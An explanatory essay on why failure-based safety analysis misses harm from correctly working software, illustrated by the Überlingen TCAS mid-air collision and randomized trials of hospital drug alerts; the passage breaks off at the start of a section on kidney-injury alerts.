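# Safety engineering and decision-support software that works correctly but causes harm

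## What failure-based safety engineering does and what it leaves out

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, plants and organizations from killing or injuring people, or from causing other unacceptable losses. It developed around missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and engineers use its best-known methods to work out what happens when a part breaks. Decision-support software, which came later, gives a warning, score, prediction or recommendation that a person or organization then acts on. For example, a hospital program might warn a doctor about a drug order, or a welfare agency's program might score claims. Such software doesn't operate machinery directly, but it can still cause harm, even when nothing in it is broken.

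### Hazards, failures and correct software

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some conditions. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines it more strictly as a state that will lead to an accident in the worst surrounding conditions. For example, a closed cooling valve is a hazard when the reaction is running, but not when the reactor is cold.

A *component failure* occurs when a part stops performing its required function within its specified limits. This wording follows the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary for systems and software, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) urges people who assess AI to use. Whether a part has failed therefore depends on what it was required to do. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody says that the brakes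 failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

Engineers also sort failures by origin. A *random failure* is a hardware failure, such as one caused by wear, whose rate engineers can estimate by observing many identical parts. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as one that has a fixed cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, though they can still look erratic. In Khlaaf's example, a program crashes occasionally, always because two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time.

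The difference matters because engineers can predict failure rates with reasonable accuracy for random hardware failures but not for systematic ones. The commission says so in a note to its standard, and *Systematic and random error in systems*, a 2018 discussion among safety engineers, reproduces the note. The distinction is not perfectly clear. In the same discussion, Olwen Morgan (2018) thought the commission's definition of random failure was incomplete because it refers to hardware degradation, whereas a few stray photons can also flip a bit in memory.

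A *specification* is what the software is required to do, whether someone wrote it down or everyone assumed it. Software *operates correctly* when it meets its specification, even if the specification is bad.

In some famous software accidents, the software was not correct in this sense. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite worth about $800 million in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a constant in the flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Most of Leveson's long analysis of the case concerns why so many rounds of checking missed the error. The accident was a systematic failure, because the software as loaded was not what anybody had specified. *Harm without failure*, which occurs while every part meets its specification, is a different and more awkward problem.

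There is some untidiness in the vocabulary here. Ron Bell, in the ILO Encyclopaedia, counts errors in the specification among systematic faults, so on his usage a system built faithfully to a bad specification can fail. On Leveson's usage no component has failed, because each did what its own requirements laid down. The two are using different yardsticks: Bell measures against what the system needed, and Leveson measures each part against what its builders were told. Her usage is the more useful one for asking what an inspection of the parts could ever reveal, and "failure" has her narrower meaning from here on. (Safety standards do ask engineers to look for bad specifications.)

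### Upward from a failed part

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, starts with individual parts and works up to the whole system. The classic military instructions are the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The seller Standards.ie now lists them as withdrawn in its entry *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980). The analyst first defines the system and what would count as failure for each item, and diagrams how the items depend on one another. She then lists every way each item can fail, using a set of standard prompts: the item operates too early, does not operate when it should, operates intermittently, does not stop, loses its output, or gives a degraded output.

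For each of these failure modes, she traces the effect on the item itself, the next assembly up and the whole system. She then rates its severity by the worst outcome that could follow, from Category I for death or loss of the weapon to Category IV for an unscheduled repair. She also notes how the crew would detect the failure, what would compensate for it, and what design change would remove it. She treats each failure as the only one in the system, but if it is undetectable, she must also consider what a second failure would do in combination with it.

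The most useful product of the analysis is a list of *single failure points*, items whose failure brings down the system because there is no spare or alternative procedure. The obvious remedy is to add a spare, but this needs analysis too. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows why. It considers two amplifiers in parallel, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If either can carry the signal alone, and they fail independently, the pair should fail with probability 1 in a million.

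A second amplifier does not protect the system from every failure of the first. Nine failures in ten leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless while the other one works. One in twenty is a short circuit, which takes down the system even if the other amplifier is working. The remaining one in twenty covers 28 rarer modes, which the handbook cautiously assumes would also take down the system. Each amplifier therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down the system by itself, and the two together have a 2 in 10,000 chance, which is two hundred times the estimate an engineer would get by simply counting spares.

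This is good engineering, but every row of the worksheet begins with an item failing, so an item that works correctly has no row. The Department of Defense stated in the opening section of its instructions that they did not apply to software.

### Downward from a harm

A *fault tree* works backward from one unwanted event. The analyst identifies what could cause the event, then what could cause each of those, until she reaches events simple enough to need no further analysis. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile (Rausand, 2005). NASA was slow to adopt it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency became reluctant to use such estimates, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after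 the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The diagram mainly uses two kinds of logical gate. The event above an AND-gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. For example, a nuclear plant loses its onsite direct-current power if both diesel generators fail and the battery fails too. The event above an OR-gate occurs if any one of the events below it occurs. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test. The probabilities of independent events multiply at an AND-gate, and those of rare events roughly add at an OR-gate.

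The same arithmetic explains why engineers add redundancy. Once a spare is installed, two events must coincide to cause the harm, where one was enough before, and the probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Engineers also work backward to set reliability targets, deciding how often the top event may occur and then dividing that allowance among the parts. Leveson quotes a typical target in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, a set of lecture slides. Unintended braking of all the wheels late in an aircraft's takeoff run must have a probability below 5 in a billion per flight. She objects that nobody can verify such a figure until after a loss. The lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787 caught fire twice in the first 50,000 flight hours, about 400 times the rate allowed by a requirement that she gives as once in 10 million.

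Vesely and colleagues stress in their handbook that a fault tree covers only the faults that lead to the chosen top event, and only those the analyst finds credible. They also show how redundancy can mislead the person who installs it. Suppose an engineer studies every event with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or more, and duplicates equipment until each has a probability of 1 in a million. The events she left out because their probability was only 1 in 10,000 are now a hundred times more likely than any in her diagram. Vesely and colleagues dismiss results such as 10 to the power of minus 16, because a number that small means the system will fail in a way nobody considered.

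In one of their examples, a system is unavailable mainly because of scheduled checks rather than failures. Hardware faults put it out of action with a probability of 1 in a million in any month. The crew also shuts it down for a five-minute check every month, which is a little more than 1 part in 10,000 of the month. The check therefore causes about a hundred times as much unavailability as the faults do.

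A fault tree can contain more than broken parts. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure from a *fault*, which is a component being in an undesirable state at the wrong time. In an early battle of the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent three messengers in turn, each with a newer version of an order. All three arrived, but in the wrong sequence, and the mix-up affected the battle even though no messenger had failed. Fault tree notation also has a house-shaped symbol for events that belong to normal operation. An analyst who already suspects that a correct warning can do harm can therefore easily add it to the tree, but nothing in the procedure gives her a reason to suspect it.

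### A drug order in numbers

The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. A hospital has a program that checks drug orders against a list of dangerous doses and combinations.

A harmful order reaches a patient if the prescriber makes an error (probability 0.01), the checking program is down at that moment (0.001), and the pharmacist misses the error (0.1). An AND-gate joins these events, and if they are independent, the probability of all three is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in a million orders. To lower this probability, the hospital buys a second, independent checking program that is equally reliable, which reduces it to 1 in a billion.

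Now suppose that a correct alert sometimes does harm. The program warns, as its rule requires, about a combination that the prescriber has already weighed and has good reason to use. The order waits until somebody can confirm it, and in 1 order in 10,000 the delay injures the patient. The total risk is then 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in a million with one program, and 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in a billion with two. Adding the second program makes the failure risk in the fault tree a thousand times smaller, but it lowers the patients' total risk by only about 1 percent.

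| Invented arrangement | Harm from missed errors, per 10 million orders | Harm from delays, per 10 million orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking program | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| One program | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Two independent programs | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000.01 |

The top row shows that, on these numbers, the original program is well worth having, because it removes nine-tenths of the harm even after counting the delays. The mistake is the second purchase. If the new program sends its own alerts and these add just 1 percent to the delays, the hospital gains nothing by buying it.

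The general point is an identity of elementary probability:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) + P(no failure) × P(harm | no failure)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, a failure is any order in which the prescriber errs or the program is down, which is about 1.1 percent of orders. Roughly 9 in 100,000 of those end in harm, and multiplying these two rates gives the 1 in a million from the tree. In the other 98.9 percent, no person or component fails, but about 10 in 100,000 orders end in harm through delay, so the risk is, if anything, slightly higher than when something has gone wrong.

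Failure analysis aims to reduce P(failure) × P(harm | failure), the probability that a failure occurs and causes harm. Better parts make failures rarer. A spare makes each failure less likely to cause harm, though failures may become slightly more common because there is one more part that can break. Neither measure reduces P(no failure) × P(harm | no failure), the probability that harm occurs without a failure. This hardly matters for a bridge cable or a diesel generator, which rarely injures anyone while it is working. For software that interrupts doctors all day, harm without failure may be most of the risk, and the hospital can't use reliability data to find out whether it is.

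Part of the gain from the second program wasn't real anyway. If both programs run on one server, an outage takes out both, and the multiplication is invalid. If both use the same drug list, an error in the list is a systematic fault, and both will pass the same dangerous orders every time. Leveson makes the general point that replicating components worked well against breakdowns of electromechanical parts but is ineffective against accidents that arise from the use of software.

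### Reliability and safety as different properties

Leveson defines *reliability* as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and *safety* as freedom from accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither implies the other. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, but operators have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so. The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

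Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, as engineers expected of such sensors. The programmers had been told that a signal from the legs meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines while the lander was still about forty meters up, and it crashed. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to a component failure accident, and thinks the type is becoming more common as systems grow more complex.

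In everyday speech, the Mars lander's engineers failed because they did not see the connection between its legs and its engines. But if "failure" includes not foreseeing something, every accident is a failure and the word no longer distinguishes some accidents from others. Such an oversight also has no known rate and no entry in a parts list, so calling it a failure would not have put it on anyone's worksheet.

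Leveson names three ways in which software can be reliable, even "correct", and still be unsafe. First, the specified behaviour may be unsafe for the system as a whole, as with the lander. Second, the specification may omit something needed for safety. In a British chemical plant, nobody told the programmers that the cooling water had to flow before the catalyst went in, and they apparently assumed that the order of the two valves didn't matter. An F-18 fighter was lost after it got into an attitude that its engineers had assumed was impossible, so the software had no instructions for it. Third, the software may do something unintended and unsafe beyond what its specification calls for.

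That last case is hard to classify as correct software. Suppose the drug checker flags every dangerous order, as specified, but also occasionally erases the patient's allergy record. It meets its specification only if a specification is just a list of things the program must do, and hardly anybody reads one that way. The buyers assumed the program would leave the records alone, and a requirement that everybody assumes is still a requirement. Leveson herself cites her former student Matt Jaffe's definition of completeness, under which the requirements must distinguish the desired program from any undesired one that somebody might build. The checker would violate requirements that were complete in this sense. Unwanted extra behaviour is therefore usually a software failure. It counts as harm without failure only where nobody, at the time, had any view on whether the program should behave that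 way.

The phrase "at the time" also means that a program can count as correct when a safety requirement was missing. An implied requirement counts only if the makers and buyers actually held it. Their designs, tests and instructions can show whether they did. If safety could be read into any specification after an accident, no unsafe program would count as correct. The F-18's engineers, for example, had no requirement for an aircraft attitude that they believed could not occur.

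Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the twenty years before her book to flawed requirements, and hardly any to coding errors. The data she offers are more limited. Lutz examined 387 software errors found while engineers were integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Those that threatened safety arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed, or because somebody had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system. This is good evidence that flawed requirements are a leading source of dangerous software. But testers caught these errors, none was an accident in service, and all came from two unusually careful projects in one industry. Leveson's claim about nearly all serious accidents rests on her own reading of the accident record.

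### Why decision support is a hard case

The lander's software controlled the engines directly, whereas a drug alert only gives information to a person, who then decides how to treat the patient. That person may be rushed, expert, or new to the ward, and may or may not be allowed to override the alert. The same correct warning can save one patient and delay another's treatment. P(harm | no failure) therefore depends on how and where the program is used, and cannot be found by examining the program alone. Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, compares a software module to a single valve, whose reliability can be assessed on its own but whose safety depends on the plant around it.

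Specifications for decision support tend to describe the output, but the hazard lies in what people do next. Khlaaf, who accuses AI developers of equating safety with a system that does what its makers intended, illustrates what is missing with two requirements for an automated car. The first is that the car must get into the proper lane before a turn, which is what it is meant to do. The second protects other road users by requiring that the car, when crossing a lane boundary, not force any of them to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a stated limit. For the drug checker, the counterpart of the second would be a limit on how long an alert may hold up an urgent order, which a committee compiling a list of dangerous doses is unlikely to think of.

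It is not obvious what counts as a mistake in a prediction. If a program gives a patient a 30 percent chance of dying within the year, neither her death nor her survival proves it wrong. Its specification can only cover frequencies over many patients, and a program can meet that specification fully and still produce a figure that leads a doctor to a bad decision.

The person in the middle also makes the harm hard to trace. When Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the official reports stopped at assigning blame, usually to the operators, and did not explain why the operators had acted as they did. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen attributed this to the practical difficulty of following a chain of causes backward through a human being. For example, after American fighters shot down a friendly helicopter over northern Iraq in 1994,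 the official account listed among the events that the helicopter's pilots had stayed on the wrong radio frequency. Their commander had ordered them to do so to guard against a different danger. With decision support, there is always a person at the last link before the harm, so an investigator can always stop there and attribute the harm to human error.

The person harmed may never have seen the software. Leveson distinguishes a system's mission, which is the reason somebody pays for it, from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. Hospitals, insurers and government offices buy decision-support software, and patients and claimants are in the position of the neighbours. A pilot is inside the aircraft that a cockpit warning is about, but a claims officer does not live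 on the benefit he stops. The claimant who does live on it doesn't know that the software produced a score, so if she complains, it will be about the officer's letter.

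## The Überlingen collision: cockpit advice against a controller's instruction

Crews have good reason to heed a collision warning in the cockpit, because their own lives are at risk. On 1 July 2002, near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, an airliner's crew did the opposite of what one advised because an air traffic controller had told them to. The airliner hit a cargo plane, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The warning software on both aircraft was working as designed.

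### How TCAS II works

The software was part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a last defence for when controllers have let two aircraft get too close. The main account of the system and the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German bureau that investigates aircraft accidents.

Each TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit has a range of up to 40 nautical miles ahead, and every second it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain, which only tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells the crew to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that if one crew is told to climb, the other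 is told to descend.

The manoeuvre is mild, with a target vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, and the crew has five seconds to begin it. If 1,500 isn't enough, TCAS II advises 2,500. A pilot has to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre manually, and TCAS II calculates its advice on the assumption that he will.

### The last fifty seconds

A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for them.

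The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute when both TCAS units announced traffic, 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor in command of the Tupolev ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. Just as the message ended, with 36 seconds left, the TCAS units issued resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

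The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within two seconds and was descending at the required rate about ten seconds later.

In the Tupolev, a pilot seated behind the others with no assigned duties pointed out that the advice was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, which the BFU attributes to an adjustment of the descent. The controller had heard no acknowledgment, so he repeated his order, and the descent continued. He also said the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right when it was on the left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

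Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the Boeing's unit called for a faster descent. The captain complied, which brought the two aircraft closer in height. Eight seconds before impact, the Tupolev's unit called for a faster climb, and the pilot in the back repeated the advice again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Boeing had been flying at 36,005 feet before its descent, according to its flight recorder. If it had carried no TCAS and stayed level, and the Tupolev had obeyed the controller exactly as it did, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, according to simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization.

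Each choice of direction was sensible given the information behind it. The TCAS units sent the Boeing down because it was about 50 feet lower, so the aircraft would not have to cross altitudes. The controller sent the Tupolev down, and its flight plan strip already showed a descent to 35,000 feet further along the route.

### Which advice took priority

The rules of the time did not settle what the Tupolev's crew should have done. The procedures for pilots issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, described TCAS advice as assistance and left pilots their "best judgement and full authority". They did not cover cases where a controller's order and a resolution advisory arrive together. An ICAO annex did warn pilots not to manoeuvre against the advice, but the BFU thought the warning was poorly placed because the annex consists mainly of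 technical specifications.

The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller took priority, but it also told pilots to follow TCAS advice that conflicted with their clearance. The Tupolev's manual was equally inconsistent. It described looking outside and correctly executing controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had published a leaflet plainly telling pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. The leaflet had no legal force here because neither aircraft came from a member state.

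The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, but not with a controller ordering the opposite. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course and passed a test, but had no simulator practice, and their airline said none of them had faced a TCAS event in flight.

The BFU listed the Tupolev's continued descent among the immediate causes of the accident and the contradictory rules among the systemic ones. It also found it understandable that the instructor thought his decision was correct. That seems fair, because he had an urgent order from a person who could apparently see both aircraft, and he was already carrying it out when the contrary advice came.

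### What the controller could not see

The controller could not see both aircraft as well as the instructor supposed. TCAS did not transmit its advice to the ground, so he could learn of it only from a pilot's radio call. Under ICAO's procedures, once a pilot had reported following TCAS, controllers were not to redirect the aircraft. The Boeing's crew made their report 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller heard none of it. Both pilots began speaking at once, which garbled the start, and the rest coincided with a call from an Airbus on another frequency.

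The controller's radar picture was also slow, refreshing every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent first became visible 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had turned his attention to the Airbus, because he had seen the Tupolev start descending and considered the problem solved.

There were also more ordinary failures in Zurich that night. Technicians reorganizing the airspace sectors had put the radar into a reduced mode, which turned off the visual conflict alert. That alert would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The technicians had also shut down the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a defect. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had alerted them to the conflict,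 tried to call Zurich eleven times without getting through.

A second controller was on duty but had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two adjacent stations because the Airbus had arrived late and unexpectedly. He would have had to give his order a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated.

Of these problems, the defective backup telephone is the clearest component failure. The main lines and the visual alert were unavailable because of planned work, like the monthly check in the *Fault Tree Handbook* example. The BFU judged that the reduced radar was good enough for safe operation. The late order was a failure by any definition, since a controller's job is to keep aircraft apart. The accident as a whole is therefore not a case of harm without failure, but once the two aircraft were in conflict, the airborne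 software did what its specification required, and its correct advice to the Boeing helped to cause the collision.

### Whether the software was correct

There is good evidence that both TCAS units worked as designed. The BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either, and EUROCONTROL's simulations confirmed that their alerts followed the design. The crash destroyed the Boeing's unit, but the Tupolev's had stored data from it, including its advice to the Boeing's crew to descend.

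It is difficult to explain why the advice never changed. Both aircraft had version 7 of the software, which could issue a *reversal*, in which the crew first told to climb would be told to descend, and the other crew the opposite. The BFU notes that reversals are needed particularly when a crew flies against the first advice. At Überlingen, a reversal would have had the Boeing climb while the Tupolev kept descending.

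Version 7 allowed a reversal only if at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advice and at least 4 remained before the predicted collision, which left a window of about 23 seconds at Überlingen. The new direction had to be predicted to give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already, in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing started at almost the same height and descended at similar rates, so they stayed within 100 feet of each other and Version 7 did not reverse its advice.

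*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, a 2006 conference paper by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, explains a second weakness. A unit kept its original advice as long as that advice would solve the conflict if its own crew followed it. A unit in a descending aircraft could therefore keep advising a climb because a climb would work, even though nobody was climbing.

The reversal logic correctly implemented a bad specification. The designers deliberately restricted when the system could reverse its advice, because pilots would stop trusting a system that often reversed itself. They also meant reversals to protect crews when one disobeyed, so it could be objected that the function failed if it didn't work in that situation. The objection has some merit, and the logic did contain a systematic fault in Ron Bell's usage, which counts errors in the specification. But the designers' general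 purpose does not cancel an explicit limit they set on how the software should pursue it.

More testing against the same specification might not have helped. Chludzinski (1999) evaluated version 7 on about two million simulated encounters, and the first stated goal was to study the new reversal logic.

### What was known before the accident

According to Zeitlin and colleagues, EUROCONTROL's collision-avoidance programme had predicted difficulties with the reversal logic, and monitoring in Europe from 2001 onward found them in practice. In January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, identifies the flawed reversal logic as a contributory factor in both accidents. Zeitlin and colleagues think a reversal might have prevented both.

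The warnings also began to include estimates of the risk. Between April 2001 and May 2002, one large European airline had two encounters in which a reversal came late or not at all. The airline was flying 30,190 hours a month, which gives a rate of about 4.7 events per million flight hours. At that rate, the 12.5 million hours flown in Europe each year would produce nearly 60 events, and Zeitlin and colleagues put the resulting risk at one mid-air collision every four years. The rate is based on only two events, but the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval still implies seven events a year.

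It is less clear how precisely anyone understood the danger before the collision. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) dates its estimate for late reversals to the middle of 2002, and says that work in the second half of that year also drew attention to reversals that might never start. Yet engineers had developed a correction, CP 112, before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated Überlingen with this correction, the software issued a reversal, and the aircraft passed safely if the Boeing's crew obeyed it.

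### What a fault tree would have shown

An engineer drawing a fault tree of the airborne equipment would probably have started from "no usable advice" and listed a dead transponder, wrong altitude data, a broken computer and a silent loudspeaker as possible causes. She would also have noticed that each aircraft carried only one TCAS unit and could legally fly for up to ten days with it out of order. The natural remedy for these weaknesses is a second unit, but it would not have helped at Überlingen, because a spare running version 7 would have given the Tupolev the same advice to climb.

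A fault tree that started from "mid-air collision" would have come closer, since it must include a crew that does not follow the advice. The engineer would join that event to "controller notices the conflict too late" at an AND-gate, but she could multiply their probabilities only if the two events were independent. They are not, because a controller who notices late is likely to give an urgent order in the same half-minute in which TCAS gives its advice. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews ignore the advice 1 time in 100, but 1 time in 4 after a late order from a controller. Multiplying as if the events were independent then understates the risk by a factor of 25, even though every piece of equipment is as reliable as the engineer thought.

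### Changes to software, rules and training

Version 7.1 addresses both weaknesses. Each unit now checks whether its own aircraft is following the advice and, if not, bases its prediction on what the aircraft is actually doing. The revision also relaxes the requirement for existing vertical separation. According to a booklet by the US regulator, the FAA, the changes improve reversals in "vertical chase" situations, in which both aircraft climb or descend together.

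Zeitlin and colleagues simulated about a million encounters for each of three models of air traffic. They counted near-collisions, in which aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and compared the total with the number that would have occurred without TCAS.

| Simulated traffic | Both crews respond, version 7 | One crew responds, version 7 | One crew responds, revised logic |
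|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO standard | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The table shows that in the European model, TCAS prevents about three-quarters of near-collisions even when one crew ignores it. The revised software lowers the European figure from 23.1 to 20.2 percent, but having the second crew respond helps far more, lowering it to 2.0 percent. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the ICAO model with only one crew responding, a European team found that the revision lowered the figure from 11 to 7 percent, while the American team found a fall from 42.2 to 32.0 percent. For encounters like Überlingen, the American team estimated that the revision would prevent 46 percent of the near-collisions that remained under version 7.

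The revised logic is safer than the old logic only when compliance falls below about 99 percent. If every crew always obeyed, the old logic would be very slightly safer. Radar recordings around Boston showed that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high proportion moved in the wrong direction. The old specification was therefore suited to a level of compliance that pilots did not reach, which nobody could have discovered by inspecting the software.

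The BFU directed most of its recommendations at rules, training and air traffic control. Three months after the accident, it asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said, unless this was too dangerous. In 2004 it asked for uniform rules forbidding any manoeuvre against an advisory, and for Russian crews to receive simulator or computer-based training that included TCAS events. It also wanted at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich at all times. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

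Another recommendation was to send TCAS advice automatically to the controller's screen. At Überlingen, this would have come too late to stop the controller's first order, because he finished giving it as the advice began. It might have stopped his second order seven seconds later, which ended the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit.

The software change took much longer to reach aircraft than to design. EUROCONTROL was still briefing pilots on version 7.1 in January 2012, almost ten years after the collision. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA expected units running older versions to stay in use "for the foreseeable future where authorized".

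## Hospital alerts that fired correctly: two randomized trials

At Überlingen, correct advice became dangerous because one crew did not follow it, but a hospital alert can cause trouble even when people follow it exactly. Two American research groups tested this by turning an alert on for a random half of clinicians or patients and comparing the results. One found a clear hazard, and the other found a possible one that nobody has explained.

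### A nearly compulsory drug alert

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the university's Brian Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter. Hospital ordering programs warned about it, but they also warned about so much else that prescribers had come to ignore the warnings.

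Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a stronger alert in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. It required the prescriber to respond when ordering warfarin with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In another trial published that year, the group used an even stronger alert, a "nearly hard stop". *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues) defines a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action altogether or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it.

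When the new alert appeared, the order for warfarin or the antibiotic could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber could get around the alert by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by calling the pharmacist.

Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, at two Philadelphia hospitals to either this alert or the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the combination. The team counted a response as "desired" if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2 percent of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5 percent of 148 in the control group.

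The trial began in August 2006, and the university's ethics board stopped it early, in February 2007, because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed promptly. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The hospitals then stopped using the alert.

The trial is firm evidence of a hazard but not of an injury, because accounts differ on whether anyone was hurt. Penn Medicine said nobody was, while Strom, talking to HealthExec, spoke of harm. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was most worried about the two patients who waited for the antibiotic. It is the best drug for some serious infections, and he thought the wait had put them at greater risk than the combination would have.

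### Why success and delay looked the same

The 57.2 percent includes every case in which the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether they had changed their mind or had meant to call the pharmacist but got distracted and forgot. Strom thought that this kind of forgetting probably caused the delays, so a patient who waited three days for an antibiotic would have counted toward that figure.

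The alert also changed who had to act. In the control group, the pharmacist telephoned the prescriber, so a busy doctor who forgot about the problem would still hear about it. Under the hard stop, the prescriber had to make the call, and if she forgot, the patient went without the drug. This was deliberately inconvenient, because an alert that was easy to dismiss would have been as easy to ignore as the old ones. But the inconvenience discouraged good orders as well as bad ones.

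If the hard-stop group had responded as the control group did, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, instead of 111. By this rough calculation, the alert stopped about 85 additional orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 orders stopped. Four is a small count, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Whether the alert was worth the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the hospitals avoid by stopping 21 such orders, which a count of orders does not measure.

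The software correctly followed its rule throughout, blocking the combination unless the prescriber gave the one accepted reason or had the pharmacist's agreement. Like the invented drug checker's specification, this one lacked a limit on delays. An analyst using STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe actions whether or not anything fails, would have reason to ask about such a limit. One possible remedy is to notify the pharmacist automatically when a blocked order is unresolved after an hour.

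The hospitals found the four delays partly by luck. The ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It agreed only on condition that somebody monitor the patients for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays. If the hospitals had installed the alert for everyone, they would have seen a large fall in dangerous orders and might well not have checked for harm.

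### A pop-up for kidney injury

*Acute kidney injury* is an abrupt decline in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. About 15 percent of hospital patients have it, and they are nearly ten times as likely as other patients to die in hospital. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, but a program can detect it from routine blood tests for creatinine, a waste product, and alert the doctor. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced these alerts before there was good evidence that they helped patients.

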